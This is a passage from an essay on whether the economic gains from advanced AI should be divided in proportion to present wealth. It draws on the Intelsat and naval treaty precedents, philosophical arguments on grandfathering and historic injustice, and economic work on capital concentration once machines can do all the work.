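There were no satellites to use yet, so the negotiators estimated future use from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American share because of calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 61% of the votes. (Forethought gives 60.1%, but that doesn't fit its other figures. Newcomers could take no more than 17% of the votes, with founders giving up theirs in proportion, and 83% of 61% is 50.6%, about the guaranteed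 minimum that Forethought reports.)

The fourteen most important kinds of decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%, rather than just a majority. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the United States had to persuade at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so Europe could delay them but not block them indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

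The United States could have built the system alone. COMSAT, the American company that managed Intelsat, had raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed. But the US government wanted a success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it expected a shared system to win more goodwill. European governments considered building a rival but decided they lacked the technology, so they negotiated for the best terms they could get.

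The most valuable concession Europe won was a promise to renegotiate. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so Europe could accept a weak position at first in return for talks later, when it would be stronger. The United States wanted control of the early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use, and cared less about what came after.

The promise was kept. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% regardless of use, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and added an assembly in which each country had one vote. Under the agreements, Intelsat regularly recalculated investment shares based on actual use. Members whose share rose paid those whose share fell, so a country that lost votes got money back. As traffic grew in the rest of the world, the American share kept falling, to roughly a fifth by the late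 1990s.

Intelsat became a private company in 2001, with developed countries' support, after regional satellite systems and fibre-optic cables had taken much of its business and the end of the Cold War had removed the American political motive for supporting it. Fights among members over shares didn't cause the change. The Soviet Union never joined and ran its own small system from 1971, so Intelsat didn't test whether the two main rivals of its time could share.

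### Applying these cases to AI

Intelsat's shares changed because members had agreed in advance to recalculate them. The IMF's shares lagged because incumbents had to approve each change. The naval ratio hardly changed for battleships, and Japan, which most wanted a larger share, left the treaty. This pattern makes sense, but three cases can't establish it. Given its politics in the 1930s, Japan might have left a more flexible treaty too, and the United States might have fought harder over Intelsat if satellites had threatened its security. Both countries were also reacting to events outside the agreements.

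The cases also all begin with governments signing an agreement, so they can't show how often negotiations based on existing strength fail. At Geneva in 1927, the same three naval powers failed to agree on cruisers, even though they could have copied a working ratio from five years earlier.

Existing strength alone did not win agreement. Japan wanted limits on Pacific bases, the Europeans in Intelsat wanted new negotiations, and the IMF's governors combined their equal percentage increase with a promise to consider realigning shares. The United States also offered Japan more tonnage than the American measure of existing strength implied. These precedents suggest that GDP or compute would provide an opening offer, and that much of the bargaining would concern other things.

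Delay would probably do more harm with AI. The IMF's 2010 realignment took about five years to come into force, which was frustrating but bearable because shares of world output shift slowly. At their recent pace, leading AI supercomputers would become about a hundred times more powerful in the same period. If shares were based on compute and changed on the IMF's timetable, they would be badly out of date by the time they took effect.

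Regular recalculation, as in Intelsat, would avoid that problem but could restart the competition for larger shares. Intelsat's formula worked partly because members had little to gain by inflating their use. They paid for every extra call and gained only a few more votes in a telephone network.

Japan gave two years' notice, left the Washington Naval Treaty, and began building ships. A country that accepts a small share of AI's gains may not have that way out. It could give notice too, but if a rival's systems were already far beyond its abilities, it might be unable to build anything that would improve its position.

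## Whether present holdings give a moral claim to new gains

Hughes offered Japan three fifths of America's battleship tonnage to get a ratio that three governments would sign, without claiming that Japan deserved it. People can accept a bargain like that and still think it unjust. In *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, Bovens (2011) writes that grandfathering is usually viewed like concessions to the Mafia, which nobody calls fair but may prevent a bloodbath. He thinks countries with high greenhouse gas emissions have a better argument for grandfathering than that.

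Few philosophers agree with him. Bovens quotes Simon Caney, who wrote in 2009 that he knew of no moral or political philosopher who defended grandfathering. According to E-International Relations' *Legitimate Expectations about Stranded Fossil Fuel Reserves*, philosophers have "overwhelmingly rejected" the defences of it. Most defences concern carbon emissions, where the total is shrinking. They may protect the 80 and 20 that A and B already hold without applying to the 900 that AI adds.

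### Property and first use

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argues that people have a right to whatever they fairly took when no one owned it, or received as a gift or in trade from someone who had a right to it. "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just," he writes. On this view, whether A should have 80 depends on how A got it.

Nozick's theory protects a person's holdings, and any income they produce, if the holdings were justly acquired. Like existing property law, it therefore protects a shareholder's profits from AI but gives a landlord who owns no AI shares no claim to them. Nozick rejects every principle that completes the phrase "to each according to his" with a single word such as merit or need, so he would also reject sharing AI gains according to present wealth.

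His best-known example shows why. A million basketball fans each pay an extra 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, and he ends up with $250,000. This breaks any pattern of distribution that existed before the season, although nobody did anything unfair, and a government could restore it only by undoing the fans' choices. If B builds a better AI system than A and sells it to the world for 900, the proportional rule requires B to hand over 720 to A. Nozick would object to that as strongly as to any other forced transfer, though A and B could agree to it by contract.

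Bovens works from John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher who influenced Nozick. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People may take parts of an unowned commons and put them to use, as long as they leave nobody worse off and waste nothing.
2. Some take a lot and others take little or nothing. The unequal result is fair because each step was fair.
3. Once further taking would harm others, the commons closes, and the existing users keep what they use.
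4. The atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases was once a commons of this kind.
5. Countries that industrialised early therefore have some claim to higher emissions than others.

One objection is that nobody limited use of the atmosphere before emissions went far past the safe level. Bovens replies with the case of a lake where regulators discover too late that there are too many fishing boats. The regulators give some weight to what people invested while fishing was still harmless, rather than dividing the catch equally among everyone who lives nearby. The European Union likewise considers how much each member's economy depends on fishing when it sets quotas.

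He also limits his conclusion. If Americans emitted 100 times as much per head as Indians when the commons should have closed, he thinks it would be "bordering on moral madness" to fix that ratio for the future. A newcomer to boating who can't get a licence can take up another hobby, he argues, but a country that can't industrialise stays poor in almost every respect.

Nozick has a similar case, in which all the wells in a desert dry up except one. The last owner can't charge whatever he likes if he was merely lucky, but he may have a stronger claim if he kept his well going through careful management. Bovens adds that this claim fades over generations, and doubts that it would help a "Malibu-surfing heir to the well". He recommends emission rights that start unequal and steadily converge.

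Even philosophers who share some of his starting points disagree with him. In *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, Meyer and Sanklecha (2017) think his Lockean argument fails and offer one based on luck. A chapter in *Having Too Much* also draws on Locke, but works out fair shares of the atmosphere starting from equality and self-preservation.

Suppose Bovens is right, and the lake then grows to ten times its size. The owners keep their boats and old licences, but nobody has used the new water, so by his reasoning it is a commons, open to anyone who leaves enough for others. The same would apply to minerals in space that AI makes worth mining. A company that mined them could try to claim them by first use, but a country with a large GDP and no mining robots could not. The company would also face the objection about industry, since a country that missed out on AI might miss out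 on nearly everything.

### Expectations and the cost of change

People also make plans around what they have. In *Individual Expectations and Climate Justice*, Meyer and Sanklecha (2011) note that people in rich countries choose careers, homes and family sizes on the assumption that they can keep emitting at about the present level. They argue that such an expectation has moral weight if people have good grounds for it and formed it under institutions that are sufficiently just, even if imperfect. In *How legitimate expectations matter in climate justice*, Meyer and Sanklecha (2014) argue that frustrating these expectations does significant harm. A government that changes the rules should therefore take that harm into account.

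In 2000, people in industrialised countries emitted an average of 11.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while the sustainable average was between 0.6 and 2 tonnes. Meyer and Sanklecha accept that the higher level was unjust and that governments may force it down. They conclude only that people have a claim to a change that disrupts their lives no more than necessary.

People have a weaker claim to new wealth from AI than to what they already own, because hardly anyone has planned their life around becoming ten times richer. Meyer and Sanklecha imagine someone who wakes up believing, for no reason, that the Austrian state will give him €50 million. He has no grounds for complaint when the money doesn't arrive. A holder of AI shares has better grounds for expecting gains, but a legitimate government may still tax those gains, as long as it considers the disruption the tax would cause.

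The argument does apply to people whose existing plans AI upsets, such as a lawyer with a mortgage and twenty years left to work. But Meyer and Sanklecha say in a footnote that people would have no good grounds for expecting to go on as before if dealing with climate change required a thoroughgoing revolution in how they live and produce things. AGI would probably bring such a revolution, so the lawyer's expectation of earning today's fees in 2045 becomes less reasonable, and her case weaker, as the technology improves.

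In *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, Knight (2013) also argues from the harm of having to change, but he gives past use less weight. He imagines two equally rich people, High and Low. High emits 10 tonnes and Low emits 5, and they must cut their total to 10. If each gets 5, High bears the whole cut. She may live where she can't get to work without a car, while Low has good public transport. Knight thinks a split such as 6 for High and 4 for Low would do less harm. If a third person, Poor, needs emissions more than either of them, Poor comes first, but High still has a stronger claim than Low. Past use therefore matters mainly in deciding between rich countries.

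His closest real example is Australia and Germany, which emitted 18.2 and 9 tonnes per person in 2009. A common limit of 6 tonnes would require a cut of 67% from Australia and 33% from Germany, so he suggests limits of 8 and 4 instead. (Knight gives Germany's cut as 44%, but a fall from 9 to 4 is 56%, the same as Australia's. His example therefore scales the limits almost exactly to past emissions, which is more than his moderate principle requires.)

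A referee objected that a slave-owner has no right to compensation when slavery ends, however much he depended on it. Knight answers that a slave-owner sees the harm he does every day, in a way ordinary drivers don't. He also considers men who lose unfair advantages at work when discrimination against women ends. Women owe these men nothing, but Knight thinks that if some men lose much more than others, the men who lose least could compensate those who lose most.

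Knight's argument depends on people having to cut back, and dividing new gains requires no cuts. When everyone's income can grow, his other premises support giving more to the poor, since he accepts that an extra dollar does more for somebody on half the average income than for somebody on twice the average. His reasoning could still support extra help for a radiologist who loses her job to AI and can't pay her mortgage. That help would depend on how much she had lost to AI, so an equally rich landlord who kept his tenants would get none.

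### Avoiding needless upheaval

Another defence does apply to new gains. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) suggest that AI could disturb the distribution of wealth and power through concentration, in which wealth or influence becomes more unequal, or permutation, in which people's future positions less closely match their present ones, as when today's rich and poor change places. They argue that anyone who thinks such shifts are bad has reason to want continuity.

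AI could cause unusually large shifts in wealth and power. If machines replace workers, more income would go to owners of capital, who are fewer than workers. The first developer of superintelligence might gain control over everyone else, and a government with automated police would need less public support. Investors may also be unable to protect themselves by diversifying, because some AI companies are closed to outside investors and prices could rise before they can buy.

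Continuity doesn't favour the proportional rule over an equal split of the gains. The proportional rule leaves both inequality and everyone's rank unchanged, but an equal split also preserves rank. If each person receives the same sum, final wealth is still perfectly correlated with present wealth. In the example, A ends with 530 and B with 470. Inequality falls, but Bostrom and colleagues were worried about it rising. Continuity does count against giving everyone the same final wealth, because that would erase the ranking.

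(Between states, dividing the gains by population could change the order, as with China, India and the United States.)

Bostrom and colleagues' argument for continuity is also conditional. They say that people might dislike upheaval because of a moral theory such as the social contract, or because they expect to lose by it. A poor person has no such selfish reason to mind. They point out that if everyone drew somebody else's wealth at random, those who started poor would gain on average at the expense of the rich. They add that people who want to help the poor usually prefer reducing inequality to having a few poor people swap places with the rich.

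They also want stability so that people can insure one another before anyone knows who will win from AI. Such insurance would move some of the winners' gains to the losers, which would depart from the proportional rule wherever winners are richer than losers.

### How present shares came about

So far A's 80 has mostly been taken for granted. Suppose A's army took 10 of it from B a century ago, and that without the theft A would have 70 and B would have 30. When AI adds 900, the proportional rule takes B from 20 to 200. Without the theft it would have taken B from 30 to 300, so B's loss from the theft grows from 10 to 100. If the gains are split equally instead, B ends with 470 rather than 480, and the loss is still 10.

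The main moral objection to grandfathering is that present shares owe a good deal to conquest, colonial rule, slavery and the luck of birth. Dividing new wealth in proportion to those shares enlarges the advantage, so anyone who proposes it needs a reason other than the existing shares themselves.

Some transfers are well documented. Haiti had freed itself from French rule and slavery, but in 1825 France sent warships to make it promise 150 million francs in compensation to the former colonists. France later reduced the sum, but Haiti had to borrow to pay it and was still repaying the debts in the twentieth century. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament voted £20 million for the slave-owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. If descendants of the colonists or slave-owners still hold some of that money, a rule that shares AI gains according to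 current wealth would give them a further payment for it.

It is much harder to say how far such events explain today's gaps between countries. The 2026 World Inequality Report puts East Asia's share of world income at about 32% in the early nineteenth century, 8% in 1950 and 25% today. Europe's share rose from 26% in 1800 to nearly 40% in 1900, and is now 17%. *The Three Eras of Global Inequality 1820–2020* (Milanovic, 2024) finds that inequality between countries rose throughout the nineteenth century, levelled off in the second half of the twentieth, and has declined since about 2000. Empires and factories both spread in the nineteenth century, so timing alone can't separate their effects. Switzerland became rich without colonies, while Portugal had a large empire and remained one of the poorer countries in western Europe.

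The income figures raise a problem for the rule even if conquest played a small part. If a share of world income gave a moral claim to the same share of future growth, Europeans in 1900 could have claimed nearly 40% of the twentieth century's growth, and East Asians in 1950 could have claimed only 8% of the growth that followed. Hardly anyone would now say that China's later growth wronged Europe. A defender of the rule would have to explain why shares in 2026 give a moral claim when those earlier shares did not.

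The luck of birth is easier to measure. In *Global Inequality of Opportunity*, Milanovic (2015) estimated how much of a person's income depends on their country of residence. He used household surveys from 118 countries, covering 94% of the world's population, most of them from within a year of 2008. He divided each country's people into 100 equal groups by household income per head. He then converted each group's average income into dollars at purchasing power parity and tested how well facts about the country predicted it.

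| What he used to predict income | Variation explained, counting countries equally | Variation explained, weighting by population |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person and the country's Gini | 66% | 61% |
| Average years of schooling and the country's Gini | 48% | 53% |
| The country alone | 73% | 66% |

Fewer than 3% of people live outside the country where they were born, so for nearly everyone these facts are settled at birth. Incomes differ so much between countries that in 2008 only about 40% of Chinese people had higher incomes than the poorest 1% of Germans. VoxEU's *Income inequality and citizenship* uses the term "citizenship rent" for the advantage a person gets from belonging to a richer country. Grandfathering would multiply that rent by the same factor as everything else.

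The third or so that these percentages leave unexplained includes family background, sex and race as well as effort, so Milanovic treats his figures as a lower bound on the role of circumstances. On the other hand, a country's average income partly reflects the work and choices of its people, even though no single resident can change it much. His figures therefore measure luck from an individual's point of view and don't show whether a whole nation deserves its position.

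Country of residence also matters less than it used to. Milanovic found that differences between countries accounted for 81% of global income inequality in 1988 and 70% in 2008, using a measure that splits exactly into inequality between countries and inequality within them. *The present and future of global inequality* (Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman, 2026) uses spending instead of income, and estimates that average consumption in India has risen from a sixteenth of the American level in 2000 to an eighth now. It projects that inequality within countries will make up more than half of the global total by the mid-2030s. But being born to rich parents in India is no more an achievement than being born in the United States.

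Holdings of capital are far more unequal than incomes. In *Capitalization of the world*, Milanovic and Ranaldi (2026) put the global Gini for income from property at 94% in 2020, down from 97% in 2000. Only 27% of the world's people received more than $100 a year from interest, dividends, rents and private pensions. If governments made AI payments in proportion to this income, and each person's property income grew tenfold, the other 73% would each gain at most $900 a year.

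### Looking for an independent reason

Someone who accepts this history might still say that large powers should get large shares because they could refuse anything less. Their ability to refuse may be a good reason to offer them such a deal, but John Rawls denies in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that it could make the deal just: "To each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice."

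Rawls illustrates the point with a puzzle from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet, and they live close enough to hear each other. Each would most like to play alone, but Matthew prefers both playing at once to silence, while Luke prefers silence. Matthew can therefore credibly threaten to play every evening, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's. Rawls objects that Matthew gets the extra evenings only because he minds the noise less. He argues that a fair bargain has to begin from a morally acceptable position, which theories of bargaining can't supply.

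A government that could build AGI alone is in Matthew's position. It can withstand the talks failing and a poor country can't, but this difference has nothing to do with what either deserves.

Present holdings may also seem to be a neutral place to start. If everyone's income grows tenfold, nobody has less than today, so it may seem that only those who want a different division need to justify themselves. Thomas Pogge disputes this in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) because of the rules that keep the present distribution in place. Other countries let whoever holds power in a state sell its oil and borrow in its name. A general who seizes power in a poor country can therefore keep the oil money and leave the debts to his successors, while rich countries get the oil. Pogge argues that rich countries' governments share responsibility for the resulting poverty because they uphold these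 rules when they could refuse to recognise such sales.

Pogge judges a set of global rules by whether it leaves people without basic human rights when another feasible set would not. Rules can fail this test even if people are better off than they were last year. A settlement that raised someone's income from $2 a day to $3 could still wrong her if governments could easily have agreed on one that paid her $20.

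Pogge also points out that when most of Africa became independent, around 1960, average incomes in Europe were about thirty times as high. If African incomes had then grown one percentage point a year faster than European ones, the ratio would still have been 20 to 1 in 2000, and the gap wouldn't have closed until the early twenty-fourth century. If governments had applied the proportional rule in 1960, the ratio would have stayed at 30 to 1.

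### Old wrongs and duties across borders

Nozick's theory includes a principle of rectification for holdings with an unjust history, under which people should get roughly what they would have had if the injustice had not happened. He admits that nobody can usually work this out, and suggests a rule of thumb as a possible substitute. If the worst-off people in a society are the most likely to be victims of past injustice or their descendants, society might have to arrange itself to make that group as well off as possible. Nozick doesn't say that any actual society meets this condition. But anyone who uses his theory to defend present wealth has to show that the wealth has a just history, or accept some correction.

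Tracing old wrongs is difficult. Jeremy Waldron, in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), points out that nobody can know what the victims and their descendants would have done with their land if they had kept it. They might have sold it or gambled it away. He also argues that changed circumstances can alter who has a right to something. In his example, several groups each own a waterhole until a drought dries up all but one. The group that owns the last one must now share it, even with people who earlier tried to take it by force.

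This makes it hard to calculate what is owed for colonial rule, and it gives present owners some protection against demands to return what they hold, but it doesn't help them claim new gains. If nobody can establish how much of A's 80 is rightfully A's, that uncertainty is a poor reason to use the figure to decide who gets the next 900. Waldron thinks people should worry less about repairing the past and more about a fair distribution now.

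A different reply is that countries don't owe one another equal shares. Rawls takes this view in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He imagines two countries that start out equally rich. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a more leisurely, rural life. Some decades later, the first is twice as rich. Rawls thinks it would be wrong to tax the first for the benefit of the second, since both chose freely. He does think richer countries have a duty to help societies that are too poor or badly organised to govern themselves decently, but only until they can.

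David Miller makes a similar argument in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). He thinks that everyone in the world has a claim to a basic minimum, but that nations are responsible for many of the results of their own decisions, so inequality above the minimum isn't automatically unjust. He also doubts that anyone could find a common measure of equality for nations that value different things. Knight acknowledges that his own argument assumes the opposing, cosmopolitan view, in which duties of justice between individuals cross borders. Milanovic's figures are morally troubling on that view too, but a follower of Miller might attribute them mostly to countries' different choices.

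Pogge replies that this attributes too much to national choices. Pupils in the same class do better or worse partly because of their own efforts, but the teacher may still affect how well they all do. And a child born in Rawls's rural country never chose its way of life. Miller answers that people inherit both the benefits and the burdens of belonging to a nation. But then citizens who inherit their nation's wealth may also inherit responsibility for how the nation acquired it.

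Even if Rawls and Miller are right, their arguments support keeping AI gains at home more than they support the proportional rule. Rawls's industrial country keeps its extra wealth because it saved and worked for it. If it later develops AI by itself, the same reasoning would let it keep most of the proceeds, whatever its share of world GDP. If a third country develops AI, the industrial country has no better claim to a share of that wealth than its rural neighbour. Someone who rejects a duty of global equality can therefore reject an equal split and still have no reason to divide the gains in proportion to present wealth.

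### Payment for sharing the risk

The dispute over borders matters less if the people who build advanced AI put everyone else in danger. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If superintelligence could kill everyone, its developers expose her to that risk without asking her. Under what Bostrom and colleagues call the Risk Compensation Principle, fairness requires people who impose a risk on others to compensate them, so she should receive some of the benefits if things go well. They apply the principle to everyone alive when the dangerous transition happens.

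This argument applies directly to new gains, because the activity that produces them also produces the risk. Even strict believers in property rights usually accept that a factory owner shouldn't endanger the neighbours without compensating them. The girl's claim doesn't depend on past conquests, a general duty to make the world equal, or whether her government can block a deal.

It also gives no reason to pay the rich more, at least if the danger is death, since the girl and a Californian investor each stand to lose one life. An economist might disagree, because governments often estimate the value of reducing a risk from what people would pay to avoid it, and rich people can pay more. Compensation calculated this way would rise with income and bring back something close to the proportional rule. Economists writing for the UN's climate panel in the 1990s used this kind of method to put a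 much lower value on deaths in poor countries, and delegates from those countries protested. Willingness to pay may help a government decide how much to spend on its own roads, but it is a poor guide to what one person owes another for endangering her, because poor people would be owed the least for the same risk.

The principle leaves several questions open. Some people may already gain enough from AI, for instance through better medicine, to make up for the danger. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that charging innovators for every risk they create, while ignoring the benefits they bring to others, could discourage useful experiments. And because nobody can compensate the dead, a payment that arrives only after success is worth less in advance than its face value.

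The amount owed depends on the size of the risk and the value put on a life. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 1% and each life is valued at $1 million. Each person would then be owed $10,000, or $82 trillion worldwide, which is about eight months of present output. At a 10% risk, the total would be $820 trillion, or about seven years of output. A world economy a thousand times larger could produce that much in two and a half days. Paying everyone for the risk would then take very little of the gains, and the risk argument doesn't determine who should get the rest.

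## Whether the rule would make today's inequality permanent

Dividing the gains in proportion to current holdings could harm anyone who hopes to rise, even if every party came by its holdings fairly. Ordinary growth lets shares change. Poor countries have overtaken rich ones, and people who started with almost nothing have built companies worth more than old family estates. The proportional rule would instead keep every party's share fixed. The worry is entrenchment, which means making present differences in wealth or power last by removing the ways they could change.

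### What a 1990 date would have meant for China

China's share of world output at market exchange rates was 1.6% in 1990, its lowest since the series began in 1980, and 16.5% in 2025, according to World Bank figures in *China*, from the data site The Global Economy. Suppose governments had agreed in 1990 to divide all later growth in proportion to each country's output that year. If the world economy had still reached $118 trillion, China would now have about $1.9 trillion a year instead of $19.5 trillion. That is about $1,300 per person, compared with the actual figure of $14,197 given in *China in the Global Economy* (Lau, 2026).

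To comply with the rule, China would have had to give about nine tenths of its present output to other countries. Chinese firms would have had little reason to build factories on those terms, so the world economy would probably have been smaller too. The loss is less extreme at purchasing power parity, where China's share of world output was already roughly 4% in 1990 and is 19.6% now. On that measure, the rule would have left China with about a fifth of its present output, rather than a tenth.

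The rule would also have protected countries that later fell behind. Japan had 3.5% of world output in 1960, almost 18% in 1994 and 3.6% in 2024, according to Lau. With a 1994 reference date, Japan could now claim about five times what it produces. The United States had less than 3% in 1820, so a reference date in that year would have protected only that share.

Growth can close gaps between countries or widen them, and for most of the nineteenth century it widened them. The proportional rule prevents either change, so a country that expects to fall behind has good reason to favor it.

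If the gains from AI are large, the rule would keep countries' shares of total output close to today's, even though, as a defender can point out, it leaves them free to outgrow one another in everything else. Suppose B doubles its ordinary output from 20 to 40 while A stays at 80. Without AI, B's share of the total would rise from 20% to 33%. If AI has also added 900, and A and B have divided it 4 to 1, B's share rises only to about 22%.

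B might still catch up later by investing its 200 better than A invests its 800. Whether a single division of the gains makes inequality permanent therefore depends on whether poorer parties can still overtake richer ones once AI does most of the work.

### How AI could close the usual routes upward

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, wealth concentrates over generations until a war or other shock breaks it up. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel argue that he was wrong about the past but is probably right about a future in which machines can do all the work.

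Trammell and Patel argue that he was wrong about the past because capital has needed workers. If owners accumulate more hammers than workers can use, each extra hammer earns less and labour becomes more valuable. Saving by the rich has therefore tended to raise wages and lower returns, which limited how much richer than everyone else they could become. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States.

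Robots that don't need human workers stay useful however many of them there are. If robots and computers could do every job, the share of income going to owners of capital, historically 20–40% in rich countries, would rise towards 100%. People's incomes would then depend on what they owned. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in real estate, which may not help produce robots if it is, for example, a modest house in Kansas City.

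Trammell and Patel first consider a mild version of this future, in which everyone pays the same tax rate, saves the same fraction, earns the same return and suffers no shocks. The Gini coefficient for income would settle at perhaps 0.95, compared with 0.63 in South Africa in 2014, the highest they found on record for any country. Every fortune would grow by the same factor, so the market would produce the same result as the proportional rule without any government adopting it.

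They expect the real outcome to be less equal, because the rich will probably go on saving and earning more. Part of the reason is unequal access to private companies. New firms often grow fastest before they list on a stock exchange, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

Economists mainly attribute this rise to the growing importance of secret technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. A large investor can pay experts to examine a company with such assets, but a small saver can't, so will offer less for its shares. Extreme inequality would strengthen the trend, since a company gains little from listing publicly if a few private investors already have nearly all the money. AI might narrow the gap between large and small investors by making companies easier to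 value or small savings easier to pool, but Trammell and Patel doubt that it would eliminate the gap.

Suppose A starts with four times B's wealth, and A's wealth grows by 20% a year while B's grows by 15%. After 30 years, A has about 14 times as much as B. To keep the ratio at 4 to 1, as the proportional rule requires, governments would have to make A pay B. Grandfathering would then lead to a more equal outcome than the market, but only if governments kept enforcing it, because A would still pull away after a one-time division of the gains.

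Without wages, B has few ways to catch up. Suppose both earn a 20% return each year and A spends a tenth of its income. Even if B spent nothing, it would need more than 80 years to match A's wealth.

Poor countries would face the same problem. According to Trammell and Patel, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years, because imported machines and methods could quickly make their many workers more productive. Lau says China rose partly this way, because joining the World Trade Organization in 2001 helped it move surplus workers from farms into industry and services. If robots do that work more cheaply, a poor country like Malawi can't follow the same path. Trammell and Patel expect each country's income per person to stay roughly proportional to the capital per person it starts with.

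Natural resources would help some countries, such as the Gulf states, whose oil already attracts data centres. But resources earn only about 5% of world income. Even if the poorest countries owned every mine and oil field on Earth, their share of world income probably wouldn't pass 5% for a long time. Foreigners also own many of these resources, including about half of South Africa's.

Great fortunes have also tended to break up, as founders with new ideas displaced old families and heirs squandered their inheritances. Trammell and Patel expect both to become less common, because existing investors would own the AIs that act as entrepreneurs and families could use trusts to stop their heirs from spending the money. Anyone who did squander a fortune would have little chance of earning it back.

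### Replies to Trammell and Patel

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that labour's share of income would fall to zero only under extreme conditions. Either people would not be worth hiring for any task, or returns on capital would have to stay above a certain minimum however much capital people accumulated. That minimum has to cover savers' impatience, which he puts at 3–5% a year, plus depreciation, the value that equipment loses as it ages. AI hardware goes out of date so fast that depreciation could be 30% a year, so the return before depreciation would have to stay above about 33%. If it fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital taking 70% or 80% of income.

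This is a good reason to doubt that labour's share will fall to zero, but inequality can become entrenched even if it doesn't. Suppose output rises from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share falls from 60% to 20%. Wages rise from 60 to 200, a little over threefold, while income from capital rises from 40 to 800, or twentyfold. Workers are much better off, but the ratio of a typical owner's income to a typical worker's has grown sixfold, and saving from wages has become a much slower way to catch up.

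Despite Albrecht's point about depreciation, it isn't clear that faster progress would slow accumulation overall, because it makes old capital less valuable but also makes new capital cheaper. Chips lose value quickly because newer ones do more for the same money, so a saver can buy more computing power each year with the same sum.

Governments could still tax the owners. Trammell and Patel think a global and highly progressive tax on capital, or on the income from it, is essentially the only way to stop inequality from growing extreme. Albrecht answers that such a tax would hurt workers for as long as people still work. Savers who keep less of their returns would save less, firms would have fewer machines, and wages would fall. He notes that governments could tax consumption or land instead. His objection is much weaker once wages are a negligible part of income, which is the main case Trammell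 and Patel consider.

They see a bigger difficulty in owners moving their capital abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, it takes about a decade for the second country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first. If capital earns 100%, this takes a year at most.

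A treaty that applied the proportional rule to states would leave each government free to tax its own rich, so it would do more to preserve the gap between Americans and Malawians than the gap between rich and poor Americans. A rule that applied to individuals would preserve both gaps, and every redistributive tax would violate it.

LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) compares predictions of this kind with those of Karl Marx, who saw capital accumulating and wages under pressure and forecast a crisis. Wages are now far higher than in his day, inequality is lower, and more people have political power. The essay credits liberal institutions such as property rights and democracy, and argues for keeping them through the AI transition. It is fair to be suspicious of anyone who extends a trend to its limit, but Marx was wrong about wages partly because factories needed workers, and Trammell and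 Patel expect that need to disappear. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes the evidence so far as mixed on whether AI has visibly displaced labour across the economy.

In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander lists several ways today's inequality might change. He thinks it fairly likely that voters would tax immortal, unemployed plutocrats more heavily than they tax today's business owners. Large families could also divide fortunes. If each generation had four children, each grandchild would inherit a sixteenth of the original fortune. He doubts that dividing fortunes this way would matter much, because some rich people would have few children and keep their fortunes whole.

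Alexander also suggests that the widest gap might be between generations. Suppose investments grow a thousandfold in the first year after superintelligence arrives, and everyone receives $50,000 from the government. Someone who invests half has $25 million a year later. A person born a few centuries afterwards, when growth has slowed, receives the same $50,000 and can never get that return.

The proportional rule treats latecomers even worse if the parties are individuals. Someone born after the reference date held nothing on that date, so the rule gives them nothing, and their position depends entirely on what their parents pass on. People who were alive then but owned nothing also get nothing. The result is absurd for people in debt, because if everyone's net wealth grows tenfold, someone who owed $20,000 ends up owing $200,000.

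### Whether relative wealth matters when everyone is rich

Defenders of the rule can accept all this and argue that a fixed ranking need not trouble anyone who has plenty. Bostrom and Drexler have both pointed out that AI could create enough wealth to meet most of what people want for themselves. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that it matters morally whether each person has enough, not whether everyone has the same. On that view, a world in which the poorest live as well as today's millionaires has no serious distribution problem, even if other people own star systems.

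People may also rarely meet anybody much richer than themselves. Alexander counts about 3,000 billionaires today and 400 billion stars in the galaxy. If people settle other worlds, most could live among others of similar wealth and need a long starship journey to meet anyone much richer or poorer.

This defence works only if growth is very large, and it leaves out people who own nothing if governments share the gains in proportion to personal wealth. It also fails for goods that nobody can make more of. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* quotes an example from the scenario *AI 2027*: penthouses in Manhattan, which move further out of most people's reach as investors in AI get richer. Alexander adds land on Earth and genuine historical objects. Suppose A has 80, B has 20, and both want the same apartment. A has to pay just over 20 to outbid B, a quarter of its money. After the proportional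 rule multiplies both holdings by ten, A pays just over 200, still a quarter, and B is no closer to getting the apartment. If they had split the gains equally, A would have 530 and B 470, so A would have to spend about 470 to outbid B.

Losing political influence is more serious than losing an auction for a penthouse. Rich people can pay for campaigns, lobbyists and news organisations, and politicians have limited attention. If everyone's income rose tenfold, rich donors could outspend small donors just as easily as before. They could then use their influence to block taxes that might have reduced their lead. So the argument that everyone will have enough depends on rules that stop people from using wealth to buy control, and a rich minority would have the motive and the means to weaken those rules.

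### Whether galaxies buy longer lives

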